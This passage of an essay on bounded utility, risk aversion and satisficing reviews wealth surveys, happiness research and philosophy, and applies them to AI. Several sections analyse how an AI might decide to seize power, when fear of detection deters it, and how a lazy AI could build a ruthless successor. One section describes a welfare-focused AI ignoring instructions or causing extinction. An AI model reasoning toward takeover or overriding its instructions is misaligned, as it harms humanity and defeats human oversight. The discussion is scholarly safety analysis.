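*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. This is the bounded curve again, but 50,000 times as steep as the version with *a* at 0.2 per million. Economists say that an agent with a curve of this shape has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that it accepts and refuses the same gambles whatever its starting wealth. An extra $1,000 in every outcome multiplies every *e*^(−0.01*w*) by the same factor, so the ranking of the gambles stays the same. With the constant at 0.01, the agent does turn down Rabin's $10 against $11, though only just, at every level of wealth. It would not risk $70 on a coin toss for any prize.

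Suppose such an agent has a 50 per cent chance of seizing limitless wealth and ends up with nothing if it fails. Limitless wealth has a utility of 1, so the attempt is worth 0.5. People offer it a payment of *x* dollars to cooperate instead, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will actually pay. Cooperation is better if

0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which holds once *x* reaches about $394. The agent then prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of everything. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this might seem a little silly, but they see no reason why an AI's attitude to risk has to seem sensible to people. Much milder curves would also do. An agent whose constant is 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral over $1,000, and in the same situation a payment of about $3.94 million would satisfy it.

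None of this shows that the comparison with humans is right. The Forethought paper gives no evidence for it and calls constant absolute risk aversion a bad model of human preferences. Bernoulli's logarithmic curve is a better guide. As a rough calculation, suppose the world's wealth is $500 trillion and a person with $1 million can try to seize it, keeping $50,000 if she fails. If she were risk-neutral, she would try even with a one-in-500-million chance of success. With logarithmic utility, she would want a chance of at least 13 per cent. Someone with $1 billion, who has more to lose, would want at least 43 per cent.

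That enormous difference gives the claim some support, but it matters only for people whose chances lie between those two figures. Most people presumably have less than one chance in 500 million of taking over the world, so they wouldn't try even if they were risk-neutral. The people with better odds are generals, heads of government and perhaps a few business owners. Failure often means prison or death for them, which would deter even someone who valued every dollar equally. They may also want power rather than wealth, and the marginal utility of power can rise as control comes within reach. Others may have no use for the world's resources because they can get what they want with far less. Risk aversion may well restrain some would-be conquerors, but nobody has shown that it restrains more of them than these other factors do.

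We also don't know whether training can produce the steep curve in AI systems. Developers can't safely train them on real opportunities to seize power, so they would have to use small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Thornley, who worked on that paper, and MacAskill report in their own paper that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones. Rabin could infer high-stakes behaviour from low-stakes behaviour because he assumed a single curve, which a trained model may not have.

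### An agent that cannot fail

The offer of payment works only if the agent thinks payment for cooperating is likelier than success in seizing everything. The formula shows why. If *p* is the chance of payment and *s* the chance of a successful seizure, the payment has to exceed

100 × ln(*p* / (*p* − *s*))

dollars on the curve in the example. When *s* reaches *p*, no payment is large enough. Here is what it takes if the agent is 99 per cent sure that people will pay:

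| Chance that a seizure succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about $1 |
| 50% | about $70 |
| 90% | about $240 |
| 98% | about $460 |
| 99% or more | no sum is enough |

The curve is the same in every row. The agent cooperates in the upper rows only because it might fail and dislikes that risk. If it were certain of success, it would seize everything, because more resources still add a little utility on a logarithmic curve or any other that always rises. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they hope that earlier and weaker systems, which can't be so confident, would take payment and help make the later ones safe.

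Fear of punishment has the same limit. Thornley and MacAskill expect that people would shut down an AI caught using its resources suspiciously, and that a risk-averse AI would be wary for that reason. Similarly, suppose a woman with $1 million could steal $10 million, but would be left with $50,000 if the police caught her. If she is risk-neutral, she is deterred only if the chance of getting caught is above 91 per cent. If she has logarithmic utility, the threshold is 44 per cent. Risk aversion makes the threat of punishment much more effective, but if there is no chance of getting caught, she steals in either case. There is no such chance in Offers 4 and 5, because nobody will ever find out.

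A steeper curve makes the agent more risk-averse, which discourages it from gambling for vast gains but can make petty theft more attractive. Suppose the agent must choose between a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 honestly and a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10. With the constant at 0.01, it chooses the honest option. With the constant at 0.1, it steals the $10, because $10 already gives it most of the utility it could have and the theft is more likely to succeed. The utility function assigns a number to each amount of money regardless of how the agent got it.

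The function 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*) creates a different problem if *w* measures human welfare rather than money. Its value never exceeds 1, but it falls without limit as *w* decreases. For an agent that starts from zero, no gain can add more than 1 to utility, while a loss of 2,000 subtracts about 485 million. Such an agent would give up any benefit, however large and likely, to avoid one chance in 100 million of that loss. It might refuse to do something that would almost certainly help people greatly, because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. In the extreme case that Forethought considers, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

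They therefore advise AI companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare. They write that respect for rules, laws and human instructions should constrain any concern for welfare that a risk-averse AI has. They would not want even a risk-neutral AI to have welfare as its only goal, since it might ignore its instructions and work on some charitable project instead.

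## Do people want unlimited wealth?

If utility always rises with wealth, a person choosing between free gifts of money should take the largest. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) gave 7,860 people a hypothetical version of this choice, and most chose far less than they could have had. The researchers asked participants to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and think about how much money they wanted in it. Each participant then picked one of eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes rising tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

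*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (Bain, 2022) notes that people who imagine getting very rich may also imagine what it would take, such as long hours, risky investments or crime, and name a smaller sum for that reason. To avoid this, the researchers used lotteries and said that every lottery had the same chance of winning. Among the five offers, the lottery corresponds to the gift, because it involves no work, no chance of losing money and no victims.

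Only a minority chose the top prize in each of the 33 countries, from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia. In 86 per cent of countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* points out that $1 million comes to only $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, describes two peaks in the answers, one between $1 million and $10 million and another at $100 billion, with very few people choosing $1 billion. The second peak included 32 per cent of the Americans in the first round of the survey.

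People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education and social class made little difference, and neither did a country's level of economic development. The choice was more common in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual, although the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire* mentions China as an exception. Those who wanted $100 billion were more likely to say they would spend it on social problems, but most would still have spent it on themselves. When they ranked their values, they put no more weight on helping others than anyone else did.

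### Why a flattening curve can't explain the answers

Suppose someone with $100,000 has logarithmic utility. Winning $10 million would add 4.6 to her utility, and winning $100 billion would add 13.8. Since both lotteries have the same odds, the $100 billion lottery is about three times as good for her. A ceiling on utility would shrink the difference but not reverse it.

Satiation comes closer to explaining the answers. A person with no use for more than $10 million would be indifferent between that prize and the four larger ones. But if such people chose at random, their answers would be spread over all five prizes, and hardly anyone chose $1 billion. Either many people preferred a smaller sum to a larger one, or they thought they were being asked how much would be enough and named the smallest such amount.

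The wording does invite that reading, since someone can leave a private space programme out of her ideal life without being willing to turn down the money for one. People also seem to give moderate answers about ideals in general. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) describes a study of 13,000 people in 49 countries, in which only about 15 per cent gave the maximum possible happiness as their ideal. If most people stop short of the maximum even for happiness, the choice of $10 million may have little to do with money.

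*Do people believe that you can have too much money* (Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel, 2022) is the nearest thing to a replication, and reports five studies with 1,504 people in Britain and Belgium. Instead of asking about an ideal life, it first asked 333 people how much they would like to win in a lottery with no upper limit except all the money in the world. The median answer was £10 million, and answers ranged from zero to a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros). In the second study, 275 people each imagined winning one particular sum and rated how happy it would make them. Expected happiness was highest among those who imagined £10 million, and lower among those who imagined £10 billion or £10 trillion. Nobody had to choose between sums, so the drop can't come from embarrassment about choosing the largest.

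The format of the question still mattered. In the fifth study, 349 people rated twelve sums one at a time and also compared them in pairs. Average expected happiness peaked at £10 million in the separate ratings and at £100 million in the comparisons. For 194 people, the separate ratings rose until £10 million and then stayed level up to £100 billion, which looks like satiation. But in the comparisons, 75 of them preferred the largest sum and another 94 preferred a sum around £1 billion. Of the 349 people, 80 (23 per cent) kept wanting more until the sums reached about a trillion pounds. That share is close to the result of the 33-country survey, in which under 25 per cent chose $100 billion, according to Bain in *Is modern economics built on a lie*.

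Many of the others expected a very large win to make them less happy than a moderate one, so they may have had the burdens of a fortune in mind. Concern for other people could lead someone to ask for more or for less. Anyone who wants to help strangers has a strong reason to take $100 billion and give most of it away. But when Haesevoets and colleagues had people divide points between themselves and someone else, those who always wanted more money showed less concern for the other person. They also scored as greedier on a questionnaire, and less concerned about fairness. Some people may have asked for less because they dislike one person having so much, but the researchers did not measure this and suggest that future studies should.

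None of these people turned down real money. Researchers can test honesty by handing in lost wallets with real cash in them and seeing who returns them, but nobody can hand out $100 billion, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing a modest amount in a hypothetical question. Most were presumably also a long way from having $10 million, so they were guessing how they would feel if they had it, and they might want more once they did.

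The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people always want more than they have. He used an American study from 1975 to 1991 that showed people a list of ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, and asked which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more goods than they had. Bain reports that economists cited this work against the 2022 survey. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable*, therefore reanalysed the same data, using all 11,865 respondents instead of Easterlin's selected subsets. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

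Reviewers objected that a list of ten goods leaves out most of what people might want. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Easterlin. Bain adds that when the same study asked about wealth in general, only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money. He also quotes a journal editor, himself an economist, who rejected the paper partly on the grounds that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation". If the editor is right, the surveys refute a claim that appears in introductory textbooks but that few specialists hold. Scarcity doesn't depend on that claim, because someone who has $50,000 and wants $10 million still has to choose what to go without.

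### Does happiness level off?

If money stopped doing people any good beyond some point, those who give a modest answer to the lottery question would know themselves well. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup poll of Americans. People's ratings of their lives as a whole rose steadily with the logarithm of income, but their answers to yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before improved only until household income reached about $75,000.

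Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no income above which happiness stopped rising. He had phones prompt 33,391 working Americans at random moments to report how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost identical below $80,000 (0.109 standard deviations per log unit) and above it (0.110). A doubling of income therefore went with a rise in happiness of about 0.08 standard deviations, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $200,000 to $400,000.

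Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, traced the conflict to the Gallup questions. Most people answered yes when asked whether they had smiled or felt happy the day before, so the questions could identify unhappy people but not distinguish degrees of happiness among the rest. In the phone data, happiness did level off at around $100,000 for the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. Their remaining troubles may be ones that money can't relieve, such as bereavement or depression. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

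These effects are all small. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was only about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, and the correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

Killingsworth and colleagues looked for a bend at $100,000, a figure they took from the Gallup study and adjusted for inflation. Bennedsen (2024), in another paper called *Income and emotional well-being*, instead estimated the bend's location from the phone data. The best fit was around $200,000, above which happiness did not rise further, even among the happiest people. But only three of the fifteen income bands, containing about 9 per cent of the sample, lie above this threshold, and Bennedsen calls for more research before anyone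 draws a firm conclusion.

Life satisfaction plateaus at much lower incomes in some countries. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, which uses five surveys, reports that it stops rising at €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and €45,000 in the UK. The thresholds are higher in Australia (€60,000) and the United States (€80,000), where satiation is only partial.

Few of these studies include anyone who is really rich. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) adds two wealthy groups that other researchers had surveyed earlier, 49 people from the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans and 2,129 millionaires. Both groups were clearly more satisfied with their lives than people who earned over $500,000 a year. Their average ratings were between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much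 money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). The differences in both satisfaction and money are large. A logarithmic curve that fits the ratings of low and middle earners would reach 5.75 at an income of a few million dollars a year. The wealthy groups rated only their satisfaction with life, so Killingsworth could not check whether they also felt better from moment to moment.

### How fast marginal utility falls

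If happiness rises linearly with the logarithm of income, the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as Bernoulli hypothesized (*g* = 1).

Chetty's estimates from working hours, and those of Boppart and Krusell, are also fairly close to 1, though the survey by Kimball and colleagues gave a much wider range.

The match between feelings and choices is less impressive than it seems, because nobody knows whether each step on a happiness scale is an equal change in mood. Moving from 80 to 81 may take a bigger improvement in someone's mood than moving from 50 to 51. In that case, her feelings level off more slowly than her ratings as she gets richer, and the *g* for her feelings is below 1.

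### What lottery winners do about work

Real lotteries come closer to offer 1 than surveys do. Because winners are picked by chance, researchers can separate the effect of the money from the effect of being the sort of person who gets rich. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used administrative records of American winners. For each extra dollar of unearned income, households earned about 50 cents less from work and paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, so they had 60 cents more to spend. Higher-income households cut their earnings by more.

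Swedish lottery winners cut back on work much less than American winners did. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that winners' earnings fell modestly, immediately and permanently. They estimated that each extra krona of unearned income lowers lifetime earnings by 0.17 kronor for someone aged 20 and by 0.04 for someone aged 60. An earlier version of the paper put the average at 0.11. The American figure measures the response in a given period and the Swedish figures measure it over a lifetime, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

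Both figures are compatible with the same utility curve. In the earlier model of working hours, each dollar of a small unearned income lowers earnings by *g*/(*g* + *m*) dollars, where *m* measures how steeply the burden of one more hour rises. If *g* and *m* are both 1, that is 50 cents, the American figure. If *m* is about 8 instead, it is 11 cents, the Swedish average. So we can't work out how fast marginal utility falls from the winners' response alone, and Chetty had to use responses to pay as well.

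Lottery winners who cut their hours are still interested in money. They accept the whole prize and use part of it to buy time off. In Sweden, most of them evidently still earn nearly as much as before.

### Whether people stop wanting more

There is strong evidence that a dollar is worth much less to a rich person than to a poor one. Data on life satisfaction, momentary feelings and working hours all fit this pattern, though exactly how fast a dollar's value falls as wealth grows is uncertain.

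The claim that money stops mattering has much less support. Researchers have found a plateau at €30,000, $75,000 or $200,000, or no plateau, depending on the country, the question and the statistical model. The richest people in the data are among the most satisfied.

Most people in the 33-country survey said they would stop seeking money at around $10 million, even if more were free. Nobody has followed enough people to that point to find out whether they do stop, and lottery winners only slow down. Offer 1 would bring the woman with $1 million to $11 million, so even this majority would probably accept it. A second gift of the same size would be a better test, because she would already have about as much as most of them said they wanted.

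## Can it be rational to stop at enough?

Aristotle thought that people who pile up money without limit have mistaken a means for an end. In the first book of the *Politics*, he distinguishes two ways of acquiring wealth. A household needs food, tools and other property to live well, and it can use only so much of them. Trade for the sake of money has no such limit, because a merchant can always add to his coins. Aristotle draws a parallel with a doctor, who seeks health without limit but not medicine. The money-maker has made wealth his end, so he pursues it the way a doctor pursues health. *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, by Hurka, cites a later passage of the *Politics* in which Aristotle says more generally that instruments are useful only up to a limit, but that more of what is good in itself is always better.

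For the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the limit depends on a person's attitude to what she has. In *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*, he argues that what matters morally about money is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same amount. A person has enough when she is content with her money, or could reasonably be, so that if anything is wrong with her life, a lack of money isn't the cause. She may be happy, or she may be lonely in a way that more money wouldn't cure. Frankfurt doesn't mean that she has barely enough to get by, or so much that more would do harm.

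On this account, a contented person can still benefit from more money. She might be pleased to have it, and might even give up something small to get it. But she has no active interest in getting richer, so she doesn't go out of her way to do it. She would probably take the free gift of $10 million (offer 1) and turn down the ten years of work (offer 2).

Frankfurt doubts that money in general has diminishing marginal utility, and her contentment doesn't depend on it. He imagines someone who loves buttered popcorn but gets little from plain popcorn and even less from butter alone. Once that person has bought the popcorn, the money spent on butter does more for them than the money spent on the popcorn did. Frankfurt also thinks the contented woman needs no hidden drawback to justify her lack of interest in more. Nobody criticises a man who happily loves a worthy woman on the grounds that he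 might have found someone even better, and the trouble of looking is only part of the reason. But Frankfurt concedes that if the contented woman faces an immediate choice between less and more of something she thinks desirable, preferring less may be irrational.

### Turning down something better

Slote, whose fairy-tale hero wishes only for a comfortable income, defends that choice. His example is an office worker in mid-afternoon who had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator next to his desk holds free snacks, and he knows he would enjoy one. He isn't dieting or busy, but he leaves the snacks alone because he is fine as he is. Slote sees nothing irrational in this. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, did not go so far. The firms Simon describes stop searching once they have a satisfactory option, but they take the best of the options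 they know of.

Slote also describes a man selling his house. A buyer has made a firm offer that the seller considers good enough, and doesn't expect an answer for several days. The seller would lose nothing by waiting and might get a higher bid, yet he accepts at once. Slote stipulates that the seller is not anxious about losing the sale, and not so rich that extra money would be meaningless to him.

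Slote argues that the seller can lose something by forgoing more money even if he doesn't want it, because what a person wants can differ from what is good for him. Someone who dies to save others may be doing what she most wants to do, but it would be absurd to conclude that dying was best for her. In the same way, a moderate person can admit that he would be better off with more and still not want it.

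Pettit (1984) argues in *Satisficing Consequentialism* that satisficing is irrational for anyone who lacks a further reason to prefer it. A seller has a reason to accept a good price, but that gives him no reason to prefer it to a better one. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, makes the same objection with two simultaneous offers for a house, $200,000 and $210,000. The seller can't justify taking the lower offer on the grounds that it is satisfactory, because the higher one is satisfactory too.

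Slote first replies that people often choose rationally without a reason to prefer one option, as when two staircases lead to the same party. This doesn't help much because, unlike the offers, the staircases are equally good. His second reply is that a moderate person does have a reason, since great wealth is far more than she needs. That wouldn't persuade a maximiser, but Slote sees no reason why the same considerations must persuade everyone.

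Slote's second reply brings him closer to his critics than he may have intended. Schmidtz agrees that someone who values moderation for itself can choose the more moderate of two satisfactory options. In a footnote, Slote says that a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may as well take the $90,000. Holding out for more can be a kind of "grubbing", but accepting a higher price that has already been offered is not. Besides, the seller can't be sure that he will never need the extra $10,000, whereas the fairy-tale hero knows that he will always have enough. Few people know that, so even Slote's defence gives most moderate people little reason to refuse offer 1.

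### Stopping early for the sake of something else

Schmidtz uses "satisficing" for a rule about when to stop looking, and he thinks it is often rational, but only because it serves a person's other aims. Suppose a seller has a firm offer of $200,000 and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that another week will bring $210,000. The expected gain from waiting is $2,000. An optimiser sells now if a week's delay would cost him more than that. A satisficer sells now because $200,000 is enough, and he doesn't have to estimate the odds. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85 per cent of them. He bought the first house he saw, which scored 85 per cent.

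Rosenberg may have missed a better house, but he had other things to do with his time. In Schmidtz's terms, he gave up a local optimum, the best result in one part of life, for the sake of a global optimum, the best life as a whole. People can't avoid satisficing by calculating exactly when to stop, because that calculation also takes time and information. For a small choice, such as which toothpaste to buy, the calculation isn't worth an afternoon.

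This explains most ordinary cases of stopping at enough, including that of someone who refuses offer 2 because she would rather spend the decade with her children. It may also explain why Slote's house seller seems sensible. In real housing markets, people who turn down a good offer sometimes end up with a worse one, and Schmidtz doubts that our intuitions adjust when a philosopher stipulates that there is no risk. The snack is harder for Schmidtz to explain, since the office worker would lose nothing by taking it and it would not interfere with any other plan. Schmidtz would have to find a reason that the man may not recognise, or call him slightly irrational.

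Schmidtz also distinguishes satisficing from moderation. Someone whose idea of "good enough" is being a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer with immoderate wants. Another person may try hard to get the most satisfying life she can and need very little money for it.

Tucker distinguishes Suzy, who is content with less, from Mary, who accepts less because she refuses to violate rights. Tucker thinks choosing less is easiest to defend when a person, like Mary, has a competing consideration. She might also have a special concern for her own family, or be pursuing two goods that have no common measure, so that the best option for one isn't the best for the other. Tucker argues that existing defences of satisficing, including Slote's, support only choices that rest on a competing consideration. Slote's moderate person is more like Mary than Suzy, because she treats not needing more as a reason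 against having it.

Tucker nevertheless thinks that the objections to Suzy fail. Her critics assume that if there is a reason to take the better option and none against it, refusing is always wrong. Tucker replies that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. On his view, until a person is well off, any improvement to her well-being both justifies and requires the better option, if nothing opposes it. Once she is well off, the improvement only justifies that option. The pleasure of a snack would then make it sensible to eat one without making it foolish not to. This position is coherent and fits the snack well, but Tucker doesn't claim to have shown that it is true, and he calls the result a stalemate.

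### When no option is best

Sometimes even a maximiser has to settle for less than she could have had. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal man owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so quickly that it is always better to wait another day before drinking it, but if he always waits, he never drinks it. Schmidtz recommends that he pick some day, such as New Year's Eve, because drinking the wine then is better than waiting for ever, even though the next day would be better still. Tucker notes that the philosopher Roy Sorensen disagrees, and holds that every choice is irrational when there is no best option.

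Slote's hero is in the same position if he can name any sum of money and more is always better for him, because he could always have asked for a dollar more. A ceiling on utility makes his problem much less serious, because some finite sum will bring him as close to the ceiling as he likes. On the bounded curve used earlier, $30 million leaves him almost nothing to gain.

Such cases show that a rational person may have to choose an option despite knowing of a better one. But they give little reason to wish for a modest amount. The hero has to stop somewhere, but he could stop at a trillion dollars as easily as at a comfortable income.

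### How much is good enough?

Anyone who stops at enough needs a standard for what counts as enough, and Hurka distinguishes two. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of goodness, while a comparative threshold is a share of the best the agent could achieve. If money measures goodness, for example, the absolute threshold might be $5 million and the comparative one 80 per cent of the largest gain available.

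| Has now | Largest gain available | Gain needed under the absolute threshold | Gain needed under the comparative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| $1 million | $2 million | $2 million | $1.6 million |
| $6 million | $10 million | nothing | $8 million |

In the second row, she can't reach the absolute threshold, so it requires her to get as close as she can. The last row shows that only an absolute threshold lets her stop for good. The comparative threshold requires her to take most of what each new opportunity offers, however rich she already is.

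Hurka finds the absolute threshold attractive for pleasure and contentment. If someone already feels fine, it isn't wrong not to make her happier. He rejects the comparative threshold even there, because it would let a bystander relieve only most of a person's pain when he could relieve all of it without any sacrifice. For achievement and knowledge, Hurka prefers maximising. Bach could have reached any ordinary standard with little effort, and Hurka thinks it implausible that his duty to develop his talent ended there. Whether "enough" makes sense may therefore depend on what the money is for. Someone who wants it for a pleasant life has a natural place to stop, but a scientist raising it for her research may not.

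### Satisficing as a moral theory

Some philosophers have applied the same idea to morality. Consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are, usually requires people to do as much good as they can. Satisficing versions require them only to do enough good, which makes morality less demanding.

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) objects that every version of the theory permits people to prevent a better outcome for no good reason. Suppose twelve villagers are ill, and it is good enough if ten recover. A nurse is about to cure all twelve, but a passer-by stops her after the tenth. A simple satisficing theory permits this because ten people still recover. Some satisficers let a person do less than the best only to avoid a sacrifice of their own, but Bradley argues that this restriction doesn't solve the problem.

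Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, tries to avoid this problem by limiting how much willpower morality can demand, rather than how much good. People needn't exert themselves beyond a certain point, but they must do as much good as their effort allows. Stopping the nurse takes more effort than leaving her alone and does less good, so the theory forbids it. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, remains unconvinced. *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes a threshold for the ratio of good done to burden borne. A ratio alone seems too lenient, because someone could meet the threshold with one cheap and very effective donation and then do nothing else.

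Bradley identifies a real weakness in a bare threshold, which sets a standard for results but doesn't limit how people may bring them about. The passer-by can meet the standard by helping the nurse or by obstructing her.

### Can a limited goal require unlimited means?

The same weakness affects a person who wants only enough for herself. If the woman with $1 million has decided to stop at $5 million, robbing the villagers (offer 4) would get her there, and her modest goal gives her no reason not to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an agent with a modest goal may even want everything there is. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. They answer "Probably not" in the section of its online supplement headed *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*

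They begin with people. A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe she doesn't start stockpiling canisters. Her preference for oxygen is satiable. Her preference for a better world probably isn't, and if she has both preferences, they are insatiable when taken together. In symbols, suppose that an agent with resources *r* has the utility

*U*(*r*) = *S*(*r*) + *I*(*r*)

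where *S* stops rising at some point and *I* never does. Then *U* never stops rising either, however small *I* is. An AI with many goals would need only one insatiable goal to want all the resources it could get, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that a messy collection of goals is likely to include one. If an AI had 20 goals, for example, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one would be 88 per cent.

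The addition is correct, but it applies only to goals that more resources would advance. Frankfurt's lonely person has an unsatisfied desire but no use for more money. The argument also omits what an agent could lose by pursuing more. Suppose an AI's satiable goals are fully met, which is worth 1 to it, and its insatiable goal can never add more than 0.001. If it would lose everything in a failed attempt to seize the world, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about one in a thousand. A very capable AI might be that confident, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares focus on such systems. For an agent less sure of success, a weak insatiable preference may have no effect on behaviour.

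An AI with a messy collection of goals may also have some aversion to harming people. Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect a weak aversion to help much. They point out that many people care about chimpanzees, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. This is a good reason to doubt that mild concern is enough, but it doesn't show that a strong aversion would fail, and the relative strength of an AI's goals matters more here than their number.

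Their next argument concerns an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. Even with this seemingly easy goal, the AI might never be completely certain that the car is red, and could always spend more resources on making sure. Suppose that a red car is worth 1 to it and any other colour is worth 0. There is a 10 per cent chance that the car isn't red, and each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first inspection adds 0.09 to expected utility, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If inspections use up no utility, the AI never stops. If each one uses up 0.001, it stops after two. Reducing that loss by a factor of a thousand adds only three more inspections.

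So an AI pursuing certainty would seek endless resources only if it were a maximiser and extra effort had little or no downside. An AI that needed to be only 99 per cent sure would stop after one inspection.

If the AI's goal is for the car to stay red forever, it might also want to protect the car from anyone who could repaint it, including aliens who arrive millions of years from now. If the goal is for the car to be red on Friday, nothing the AI does on Saturday can affect whether it succeeds. A deadline therefore limits how long the AI has a use for resources, but it doesn't limit how many the AI might want before then.

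Yudkowsky and Soares add that a fully satisfied AI could still be dangerous. It might see people as a threat because they could build a rival, or it might ruin the Earth while gathering what it needs. Here their argument no longer depends on an insatiable goal, only on an AI that doesn't mind harming people, like the woman who would rob the villagers to reach $5 million.

### Would a lazy agent stay lazy?

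A satisficing agent doesn't have to maximise, but it may not simply do a modest amount of work and stop. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might well do so, and that a lazy AI might build a more driven one to do its work. This is a good objection to relying on satisficing alone, because if any plan that gets the job done is acceptable, so is building a ruthless assistant. To rule that out, the agent would need some objection to the plan itself.

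*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* also casts doubt on whether laziness would last. Many people who seem lazy grab lots of resources in a board game, and according to the paper, they lack easy opportunities rather than ambition. But the example also suggests that people can pursue an ambitious goal and still accept limits on how to reach it, since most players who try to buy up the whole board don't steal from the bank when the others leave the room.

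*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes the point about adding up preferences as a simplification. Its underlying claim is that a mind pushing towards a goal has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little and makes sure nothing else pushes harder. It predicts that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a superficial change, which would disappear as the AI became more capable. It bases this on a reading of past research rather than on a test of such a system.

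*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources, so that they needn't do anything subversive to get it. The proposal would work best if such wants were an AI's main reason for misbehaving. If the AI also wanted to disempower its developers, satisfying these wants would free it to concentrate on that. Redwood's researchers don't expect the method to be enough once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

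### What can be predicted about easily pleased agents

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) examines how much anyone can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he draws its goals at random without favouring any outcome. He proves that if one choice keeps open everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to take the first.

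The prediction can fail when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. Tarsney describes a choice between two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, the first kind lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An easily pleased agent, for whom nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first kind and 0.92 from the second. It does better with the first because it can rule out the worst case. An agent that is hard to please, for whom one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0, gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second, which gives it a better chance at the one result it values. We therefore can't say which choice is more likely without knowing which sort of agent is choosing.

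Easily pleased agents may therefore still seek defensive power. Near-absolute power would allow an agent to do both, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or the costs are very high. An easily pleased agent often has very good prospects. Suppose that leaving people alone gives it an expected utility of 0.99, while a bid for absolute power gives it 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. An agent that expects only 0.1 from leaving people alone would try with any chance above 10 per cent.

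Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and developers try to make sure they aren't. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and decline to seek it even when doing so would best achieve its other goals. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. But people do know something about each other and about the AI systems they train. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seizing power wouldn't seize it, even if its other goals were insatiable.

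## Does caring about other people's welfare shrink or enlarge an agent's aims?

A woman who wants only $5 million may still rob the villagers to get it, unless she cares what happens to them. To include that concern in her utility function, we can add each other person's utility to her own, multiplied by a welfare weight α:

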